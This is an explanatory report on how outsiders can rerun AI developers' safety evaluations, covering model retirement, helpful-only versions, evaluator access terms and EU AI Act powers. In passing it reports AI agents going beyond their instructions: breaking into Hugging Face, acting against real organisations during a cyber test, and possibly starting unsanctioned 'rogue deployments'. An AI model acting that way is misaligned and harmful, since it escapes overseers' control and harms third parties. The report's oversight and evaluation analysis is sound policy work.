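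The promise covers Claude Fable 5.1 and, in effect, Claude Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights. It may not cover the earlier helpful-only snapshot that produced several of the biology scores published for Mythos 5.1. The promise mentions neither helpful-only versions nor intermediate checkpoints, and Anthropic doesn't define "significant internal use". The phrase most naturally describes models that the company's staff use in their work, so a checkpoint used only for testing probably falls outside it. Anthropic may keep such checkpoints anyway. It could remove the doubt by extending the promise to every version whose test results it publishes.

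Outsiders have to trust Anthropic that the weights still exist, since it has offered no technical proof. Its promise to keep them lasts only as long as the company does. Depositing the weights with a third party could avoid that limit.

### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Anthropic has gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on January 5, 2026, but kept it on claude.ai, its chat service, for all paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It also offers the model on the API by request and says it intends to grant access liberally. The API is the better choice for rerunning an evaluation, because a chat service gives testers little control over the system prompt and settings and is slow for asking hundreds of questions.

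Anthropic started with Opus 3 because many users and researchers found its character compelling and Anthropic considered the model unusually interesting to study. It did not commit to doing the same for other models. A researcher who needs Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic retired later in 2026, can ask for access, but Anthropic has made no such offer.

In some cases, a developer may be able to keep using an OpenAI model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity through the company's sales team. This might suit a company whose product depends on an old model, but it is likely to be too expensive for most academic groups. The offer also doesn't commit OpenAI to preserving any model. Google Cloud describes its retired models as "permanently deactivated", which rules out ordinary access but leaves open whether Google keeps the weights.

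### What to do before a retirement date

The best time to rerun an evaluation is in the first weeks after release. An early run leaves time to ask the developer about a mismatch and to test again if it corrects its description of the set-up. Waiting for a deprecation notice is risky because a Claude model may be withdrawn two months after the notice, and a Gemini model two weeks or less after it.

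If the provider has already set a withdrawal date, outside evaluators should run the recommended replacement on the same questions while both models are available. OpenAI advises customers to compare the two before they switch. For evaluators, this may also be the last chance to measure how far the versions differ on that test. Someone who can reach only the newer model later can then use the comparison to relate its scores to the old ones.

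Researchers need to save raw outputs from the first request. Sarkar's software began saving them only partway through the study, so Sarkar had to leave gpt-oss-20b out of the analysis of what changed between runs. Sarkar recommends treating raw outputs as the main product of any study that uses a hosted model, and dating every measurement and ranking. In their guidelines for software engineering research, which Sarkar cites, Baltes and colleagues (2026) also ask authors to report session traces. It would help if authors added the model's announced retirement date, so that readers who doubt a result know how long they have to check it.

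Researchers should apply for continued access while the model is still running, and name the exact snapshot, the published result and the test they want to repeat. It is also sensible to open an account and make real use of a model soon after its launch, because Google let only past users keep access to Gemini 2.5. If the developer refuses, researchers can look for a cloud platform that serves the same snapshot and retires it later.

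## Versions never offered to the public

Developers have published many safety results for model versions that, unlike retired models, were never sold. These may be helpful-only versions, models with their filters switched off, or models that the developer kept for itself or a few chosen organisations. Outsiders can use these versions only if the developer agrees or the law compels access.

### Why developers test models that don't refuse

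If a developer asks a model how to grow a dangerous virus and the model refuses, the developer learns that the safeguards worked on that question, but not whether the model could have answered it correctly. This matters because a user may find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals), and a thief with a copy of the weights could train the refusals away.

The simplest way to get more answers from a finished model is to switch off the filters around it and leave its weights unchanged, though it may still refuse because of its training. A developer can remove those refusals too, either by starting from the pretrained model and not teaching it to refuse, or by training a finished model further until it complies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines a helpful-only model as one that answers any request, even a harmful one, and attributes this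 to "post-training methods" without naming them.

The version a developer tests can differ greatly from the one it releases. To estimate the worst case for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might and tested whether it could reach the "High" level of biological or cyber capability. Anyone can download gpt-oss, but not the fine-tuned version that OpenAI tested. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise to do so. The reviewers' comments led OpenAI to change its fine-tuning procedure, but nobody outside the company reran the tests.

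Developers withhold helpful-only versions because these don't refuse harmful requests, which is also why developers find them useful. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one to plan a cyberattack. They also mention the damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour became public, which is not a safety reason.

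As released models refuse more requests, they become less useful for checking these results. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so two researchers could send it the same questions and get different numbers of refusals. A researcher who suddenly sends hundreds of questions about hacking might be moved into the higher-risk group partway through the test.

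### Models with restricted release and models used internally

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so most researchers could not use it even with its safeguards on. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body within the government's science department, tested two checkpoints of the model. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the earlier checkpoint completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10.

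Anyone who quotes a score for "Claude Mythos Preview" therefore has to specify the checkpoint. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time, so the two results don't show that the later one was better at this task. There is some other evidence of improvement, because the later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Accounts of GPT-5.5's results on The Last Ones also differ slightly. The same article gives 3 of 10, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 2 of 10.

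Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, or never release them at all. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents running inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust. The report describes the companies as a group and avoids inviting comparisons between them. Anyone who wanted to repeat a test would need the companies' help even to learn which model was tested.

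More results of this kind are likely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have too often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, cites the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. The argument is sound, but the public can't check results from earlier checkpoints by rerunning the tests on the released product.

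### What a rerun on the public model can establish

A researcher who can't get the helpful-only version can still use the public model to narrow down what its score could be. Take an invented test of 200 questions, on which the public model gets 90 right, gets 50 wrong and refuses 60. If removing the refusals changes nothing else, the score without refusals must lie between

lowest = right / all = 90 / 200 = 45%

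highest = (right + refused) / all = (90 + 60) / 200 = 75%.

The lower figure is the model's score if it would get every refused question wrong, and the upper figure is its score if it would get them all right. The gap between them equals the share of refused questions, here 30%. If a model refused 91.5% of the questions, the rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the gap would be 91.5 points and the researcher would learn almost nothing from the bounds. Most capability tests should provoke fewer refusals than a set of deliberate jailbreaks.

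Dropping the refused questions gives a score of 90 out of 140, or 64%, which is right only if the model would do equally well on the questions it refused. There is no particular reason to expect this, since the refused questions are presumably the most dangerous and may also be harder than the rest.

If the questions are multiple choice with four options, the researcher can raise the lower figure. Random guessing on the 60 refused questions would get about 15 right, which would bring the total to 105, or 52.5%. This assumes the model would do at least as well as guessing, which is usually reasonable but can be wrong if the questions contain traps.

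Suppose the developer reports 85% for its helpful-only version, which is 10 points above the highest possible score. If the two runs are treated as independent samples of 200 questions each, chance explains a difference of up to about 8 points. Refusals and chance together therefore can't easily account for the result, and the researcher has a good reason to ask about the version and the set-up. A reported 70% would fit within the bounds, but it would imply that the model can answer 50 of the 60 refused questions, or 83%, although it managed only 64% of the others. This is possible, but the researcher could reasonably ask the developer about it.

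The proviso that nothing else changes can fail for several reasons:

- A helpful-only version has different weights, and the difference in training can affect answers that have nothing to do with refusal. OpenAI's o1, for example, sometimes scored higher with its safety measures on.
- A model can refuse without saying so, by giving a vague or incomplete answer that the grader marks wrong. If 10 of the 50 wrong answers were of this kind, the highest possible score would be 80% instead of 75%.
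- A filter may send some questions to a weaker model instead of refusing them.
- In a long task, one refusal can end the attempt. Without it, the model would have taken further steps, each of which might succeed or fail, so a count of refused questions no longer describes what is missing.

A developer can help without giving anyone access to the withheld version. It could publish the helpful-only version's result on each question, or send the results privately to the researcher, who could then compare the two versions on the 140 questions that the public model answered. If the helpful-only version got 92 of them right, against 90 for the public model, the proviso would look reasonable. If it got 120 right, the extra training or the set-up must have changed much more than the refusals. The comparison depends on the developer's own records, so it can reveal an inconsistency but can't rule out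 a false report.

A rerun on the public model exposes faults in the test and measures the protection that customers actually get. To measure that protection against a determined attacker, the researcher must also try to get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues point out that a provider may also cap requests so tightly that the researcher can't collect enough answers for a reliable estimate.

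### Who has had access

Several outside organisations have tested versions that the public couldn't use. To compare their results with the developer's, a reader most needs to know which version they had, whether its safeguards were on, and how long they had it. Public accounts often leave out at least one of these.

In the clearest recent case, the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security specialists had reviewed the network's design and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and warned that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use.

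Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 74%. The institute's blog post mentions that no defenders were active and that a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, both of which made the task easier.

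If an outsider ran the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra on an exact copy of Zero Energy, the safeguards would probably stop the attack early, and the outsider might record 12 failures. Those failures would not contradict the institute's result, because the two tests measure different things. When the institute tested GPT-5.5, it measured the model's cyber capabilities and OpenAI's safeguards in separate exercises, according to Digital Watch.

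Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters. The companies also shared details such as the filters' design, their known weaknesses and the scores they assigned. This helped the institutes look for ways around the filters. Unlike access to a helpful-only model, it was used to test the filters rather than the model behind them.

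OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey response that outside assessors of o3, including METR, Apollo and the two government institutes, received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biosafety groups versions with and without safeguards, and some other groups could read the model's raw reasoning. It also invited biology experts to try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model, and they judged how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

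The time allowed has varied widely. Charnock and colleagues write in one passage that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that they had one week. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR got access to GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before its release, and worked on it for three of those weeks. This was, miclchen thinks, the longest documented period among models of the time. If METR kept its access until release, it had exactly 20 business days, the period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

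A longer period before release can complicate reruns. Charnock and colleagues note that the developer may change the model a good deal in the meantime, so that the version evaluators tested in the first week differs from the one customers get. Developers could avoid this problem by giving evaluators a day or two with the final version to repeat a few of the tests.

| Evaluator | Version | Safeguards | Time |
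|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | GPT-5 before release | Unclear | Up to 4 weeks, 3 of them active |
| Apollo and the UK institute, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | Unclear | A week or less |
| UK institute, 2025 | Snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 before release | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR, early 2026 | Most capable internal models at four companies | Unclear, but with raw reasoning | One-month assessment period |
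| UK institute, late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Cyber safeguards off | Unclear |
| Apollo, from late 2026 | Selected OpenAI models and training checkpoints, some unreleased | Unclear | 4 months |
| Transluce, from December 2026 | A handful of OpenAI models, at least one of them internal only | Unclear, but with raw reasoning | 6 weeks |

The last two rows are examples of a newer arrangement, in which evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

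OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will look for attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit research lab's review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the interpretability company Goodfire will study the models' internal workings.

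The public could learn much more about how models behave during training from these projects than from a quick test before launch, but the projects are not designed to rerun developers' evaluations. Transluce comes closest, since it will review OpenAI's evaluations and can use some of its own, but it will have to leave out some of what it finds.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Evaluators and developers need a shared way to describe access, because "early access" can mean anything from a chat window to a view of the model's inner workings. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which they match to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

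| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; raw reasoning; filters on or off | Fine-tuning; token probabilities; choice of sampling method; responses of the filters | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with a custom objective; direct access to the filters |
| Set-up | System prompt; tools and permissions | Sampling settings; non-public tool configurations | Design of the agent harness |
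| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Gradients show how a small change to each weight would change the result. Both help evaluators look for abilities or intentions that don't show up in a model's answers, but people don't need them to reproduce a published score.

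Level 1 includes helpful-only versions and checkpoints, so it covers the model access that most reruns require. A rerun also needs sampling settings and a description of the developer's methods, which appear only at Level 2, and the design of the agent harness, which appears only at Level 3. A Level 1 evaluator could therefore have the right weights and still get a very different result on an agent test, as GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses showed. Charnock and colleagues allow companies to mix levels, so a company could sensibly combine Level 1 model access with whatever information about the set-up the test requires.

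None of the levels includes continued access after release, although Charnock and colleagues write that stable access to the same model, even after newer versions replace it, is important for independent replication. Including such access in the first level would make their scheme more useful to researchers who study a result long after it is published.

They based the levels on public information and acknowledge that companies may already give evaluators more access than is publicly known. In January 2026, they wrote that no outside evaluator had tried Level 3 model access on a closed model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI may change that.

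Brundage and colleagues more broadly want auditors to check a company's safety and security claims as a whole. Auditors would have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, with the depth of access depending on the scope of the audit. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide, whereas the levels of Charnock and colleagues describe what an evaluator can see and do.

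At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, presumably including which checkpoint they are testing. Only the fourth level would let them rule out serious deception, such as a company supplying a less risky checkpoint than the one in its system card. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the third and fourth not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Access to the tested version is therefore useful well before anyone can prove its identity, but evaluators should state in their reports whose word they relied on.

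### Developers' concerns and the available safeguards

Misuse is the most serious concern, and an incident in 2026 gives it some support. In a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations outside the test. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could really do. The legal news service Out-Law reports that the institute listed the disabled safeguards among five factors that may have contributed to the incident.

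No evaluator in this case had bad intentions. A well-resourced government institute lost control of a test because the models went beyond their instructions. Developers can fairly conclude that non-disclosure agreements and background checks are not enough. The institute has since changed the security of its testing environment and says more work remains.

The incident is weaker evidence against reruns in general, because those agents had internet access and worked on their own over many steps. A researcher who wants to repeat a 200-question virology test needs only text answers, and the developer can block every other function. The answers may still be dangerous, so the developer may want to keep them on its own machines and let the researcher grade them there.

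Theft of the weights is a smaller concern when evaluators query the model through an API, because the weights stay on the developer's servers. Deeper access raises the risk, since researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a closed model's size and design. Few reruns require these probabilities, so developers can usually withhold them.

Trade secrets are harder to protect because evaluators who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, logs of every action, and reading rooms for sensitive documents. Other industries use these methods routinely. Newer techniques could let an evaluator run a test without seeing the model and prove the result afterwards, but they are still slow and cumbersome on large models.

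All of this takes staff time, and a company near a launch date has little to spare. A standard agreement, a single contact person, and a narrow request would each reduce the work. Loading one checkpoint and answering a fixed set of questions takes much less time than hosting a team for four months. But if the developer has retired the machines or the code for that checkpoint, even a small request could take a lot of work.

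Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh these costs, since companies often undertake outside assessments that no law requires. But this shows only that companies find their current level of access worthwhile, not that they would find deeper access worthwhile too. A better argument for helpful-only access is the public's interest in knowing whether a safety claim is true, which a company may not weigh as heavily as an outsider would.

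For a limited rerun, the proposed safeguards address the concerns about theft, staff time and trade secrets fairly well. They address the concern about misuse only when the evaluator has strong security and the test is suitably confined. Giving helpful-only models to any researcher who asks would be reckless, but these concerns don't easily justify refusing every request from a qualified group.

### Access at the developer's discretion

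All the arrangements in the table depend on the developer's consent, including those of the UK institute, which describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. A developer can choose who tests its models, when and under what conditions. It can also decline to invite the same group again, so an evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to soften its criticism.

METR acknowledges this pressure. It wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of its 2026 assessment and smaller decisions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions, which it stands by. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could also withdraw without public notice. Four companies took part to the end, and readers can't tell whether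 any others started and withdrew.

Contracts can restrict what evaluators publish. In 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which require them to submit research for written approval before publishing it. Under these excerpts, "versions and snapshots" that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date count as non-public models, and their outputs are confidential. This restriction ends at launch for an ordinary model, but a helpful-only version or near-final checkpoint is never launched, so the restriction could continue even after the product is retired. In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

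Some terms have improved since then. The companies in METR's 2026 assessment had no right to approve the industry-level report, though they could redact information about themselves. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI and takes no payment for the pilot. It can ask for more access as it goes along, and it will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Apollo can explain publicly how any redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

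Other terms remain restrictive. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, which no one else can test. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gives someone other than the company's managers a chance to act on them but doesn't help researchers who want to compare scores. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

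NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders "employee level" access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but finds that the programme falls short of Altman's commitment. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which might prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion.

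The evaluators' findings may still be right. An evaluator with incomplete access knows more than one with none, and the UK institute's results on GPT-6.2 Astra cast doubt on the idea that the model is harmless. The main danger is that developers may grant access for the tests they expect to go well and refuse it for the others. Readers can judge whether this is happening only if evaluators publish the requests that developers turned down.

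Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods before people move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want auditors to be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it. But an evaluator that needs a company's permission to work depends on that company to some extent, even if it accepts no money. Standard terms would reduce that dependence, and a legal right of access would reduce it further.

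### What a written access request should specify

A precise request is easier to grant than a general one, and harder to refuse without giving a reason. The request should cover these points.

1. **The result and the claim.** Name the score, the document and its date, and state what the rerun is supposed to establish. OpenAI itself recommends that evaluation reports specify the claim that their set-up addresses.
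2. **The version.** Give the developer's own label for the checkpoint if there is one. List acceptable substitutes in order, such as the helpful-only version, then the released weights with filters off, then the product for vetted users.
3. **The safeguards.** Ask separately about refusal training, the system prompt, input filters, output filters, switching to other models, and any limits on the account. "Safeguards off" is too vague.
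4. **The set-up.** Request the harness, reasoning effort, sampling settings and limits on length, along with the developer's result for each question.
5. **The amount of work.** Ten runs of a 200-question test require 2,000 answers, while 12 cyber runs of five hours each take 60 hours if they run one after another. State the number of requests per hour, the total and the number of working days, with some time to repeat failed runs.
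6. **A fixed version.** Ask the developer not to change the weights or filters during the work, and to keep the version for an agreed period afterwards in case of a dispute.
7. **Security.** Say who will have access, on which machines, whether the model needs the internet, who will keep the outputs and when they will delete them. Ask for no more access than the test requires.
8. **Publication.** Get written permission in advance to publish results from an unreleased version, including unfavourable ones. Give the developer a deadline for corrections, limit redactions to named types of information, and keep the right to say what was removed and why it matters.
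9. **Money and conflicts of interest.** State who pays for the computing and for the researchers' time, and disclose any other ties to the developer.
10. **A fallback.** If the developer won't give access, ask it to run the researcher's questions on the version itself while the researcher watches, and to return the raw answers. Ask for any refusal in writing, with permission to publish it.

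## Regulators' legal rights to the tested version

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to order a developer to open a model for testing. A developer can refuse a researcher's request without giving a reason, but if it refuses the Commission, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. US states with laws on advanced AI collect documents rather than ordering access, and the UK government tests models by agreement with developers.

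### The EU's powers in order

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has rules for providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers have extra duties if their models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. A July 2026 press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, lists biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among its examples. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers directly.

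The European Commission's first tool is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documents that the Act requires and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Commission can find out this way which version a developer tested, but it doesn't get the model itself. A developer can ignore a researcher's question about a checkpoint or answer it vaguely, but it can be fined for giving the Commission an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

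According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check that its provider complies with the AI Act if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

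Either ground could justify a rerun. If a developer can't explain which checkpoint produced a score, its documents may well be insufficient. If a score puts a model just below a dangerous threshold, the second ground, systemic risk, fits better. Neither ground would easily justify rerunning an ordinary programming benchmark, because the result would reveal little about compliance or systemic risk.

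The Commission can then request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for failing to comply. Before the request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. That dialogue would be a good time to ask which checkpoints still exist.

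The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It can choose them through an open call or directly from the scientific panel, which had 60 members when it was set up, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). In assessing an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with model providers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically exclude an expert, but the groups with the most experience of testing unreleased models, such as METR and Apollo, have recent agreements with developers. The provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons.

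Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that it finds acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Cornelißen lists refused access among the grounds for a fine under Article 101 and mentions only the higher maximum. Cornelißen is probably right, because the Act uses the lower figures in Article 99, for misleading national authorities.

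Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model might protect the public, but it would stop outsiders from rerunning tests on it through ordinary access.

### What an access decision can demand

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. Under Article 2, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components, conditions and deadline. Access may include:

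- an API or internal access;
- source code and model weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it;
- every level of access that the provider's employees have.

The list is not exhaustive. On paper, it goes further than the voluntary arrangements that outside evaluators have described. The Commission can issue a binding decision that requires employee-level access, which companies now offer only by choice.

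Two other clauses are useful for reruns. The decision can set minimum requirements for speed and volume, which would stop a provider from capping access at a few questions an hour. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraints "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". Filters that block a biology test would seem to be such a constraint. Trained refusals are a harder case because they are part of the model itself.

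The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". To repeat a 200-question test, the Commission would need the right version and its settings but probably not a copy of the weights, so a provider could reasonably challenge a demand for the weights.

The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that could track its access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that can read the test questions could train later models on them, or recognise the tester's account and treat it differently. But logs help to catch misuse and theft, and could help to establish which version gave an answer, so an evaluator who has them switched off should keep equally detailed records. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes an earlier draft that would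 have allowed the Commission to have logging measures removed as well as disabled. The final text mentions only disabling them.

### Test request 1: a retired snapshot

The powers are only four months old, so how they apply to a particular version is largely open to interpretation. Suppose the AI Office wants to rerun a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025 and retired on November 30, 2026. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, so the model should still exist.

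Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires a model to still be on sale for the Commission to get access to it. The most natural reading is that a provider must make a retired model available if it still has the weights. Anthropic could object that a withdrawn model no longer poses a risk. That would be a fairly strong argument against an evaluation meant to investigate systemic risks, but a weak one against an evaluation meant to check compliance, because a provider may have broken the rules while it was selling the model, and the Commission normally has five years to fine it.

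Access to an old version could lead to a dispute over cost, because someone has to load the old weights onto suitable machines and get the old code working again. The regulation requires access without undue delay but doesn't specify who pays. The provider would presumably bear the cost, since it has the duty to provide access.

Older models are harder for regulators to access. The AI Office must wait a year longer to enforce the rules for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). For a model like OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025, enforcement can't begin until August 2027. OpenAI will shut o3 down on its standard API almost eight months before that, on December 11, 2026, and has not publicly promised to keep the weights. The Commission might argue that it can investigate systemic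 risks sooner, because the second ground doesn't depend on a breach of the rules, but a provider would probably contest this.

### Test request 2: a helpful-only version

An example of the second request is one for the earlier helpful-only snapshot that produced several of the biology scores for Claude Mythos 5.1. Customers never had access to this snapshot. The Commission's access depends on whether it counts as part of a model covered by the Act.

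The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argue that this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. They were discussing agents that broke into outside systems during tests, but a developer could use the same argument to withhold a checkpoint. By contrast, Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

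The Commission has good arguments for access to this snapshot. In its 2025 guidelines, it treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, which would normally include a helpful-only branch. Some of Anthropic's employees presumably used the snapshot to run the tests, and the Commission can ask for any access employees have. Anthropic also used the scores to decide how to safeguard a product it sells, so it would be hard to describe the snapshot as purely a research model.

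The argument is weaker for a checkpoint with no connection to a product on sale. A model that a company uses only for its own purposes and never offers to anyone may fall outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines also do not bind the courts.

If a developer never made a helpful-only version, the regulation doesn't clearly oblige it to train one. The Commission could ask the developer to switch off the filters. With access to the weights, the Commission's experts could also try to train the refusals away, although this would create a different version from the one in the system card.

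The EU's voluntary code of practice offers another way to get a helpful-only model. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to give independent outside evaluators free access to the riskiest version of a model on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version", if one exists. Models that are as safe as ones already assessed are exempt. According to Christoph, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta.

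This commitment is more useful to researchers than the Commission's own powers because researchers can apply directly to the developer. But the version it covers corresponds to a model on sale and may not be the snapshot that produced a published score. The signatories also decide which evaluators qualify, using criteria they publish.

### Test request 3: a deleted checkpoint

An access decision cannot recover a checkpoint that the developer has already deleted, and none of the EU texts requires a provider to keep a checkpoint because it was tested.

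The AI Act requires providers to document how they trained and tested a model, with the results, and to keep this documentation up to date. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* explains which documents every provider needs, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the code's signatories must keep them for ten years after the model goes on the market. Under Measure 10.1 of the code's safety chapter, providers of models with systemic risk must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. A developer can meet these duties after deleting the model's weights, because they only cover records about the model. The implementing regulation has rules on access, experts, fines and the format of written replies, but none on preserving models.

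The code's requirement that evaluations be reproducible could be read as a duty to keep the model, since nobody can reproduce an evaluation without it, but this reading is strained. A developer could reply that its evaluation was reproducible at the time, and that the code, which sets a ten-year retention period for documents, would have mentioned weights if it were meant to cover them.

The records may still allow a partial check. Signatories' reports to the AI Office include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples from a 200-question test cover 2.5% of it. With all 200 answers, the office could regrade the test, but it couldn't find out whether the model would give the same answers again.

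Whether the developer can be fined probably depends on when it deleted the checkpoint. Deleting it after receiving an access decision would clearly be a failure to provide access. It is hard to say the same if the developer deleted it as part of routine housekeeping before anyone asked for access. If the deletion happened between those two points, for example during a structured dialogue, the Commission could argue that the developer was negligent, but the outcome would be uncertain.

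The Commission can also order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence of an infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The regulation mentions blocking a model from the market only as an example, so an order to preserve a checkpoint might also be possible, though the conditions are strict. It would be simpler to ask about checkpoints early and add a preservation condition to the access decision.

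The gap matters because investigations can take a long time. Each formal request restarts the five-year time limit for a fine, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer could face a fine in 2035 over an evaluation of a model that disappeared in 2026.

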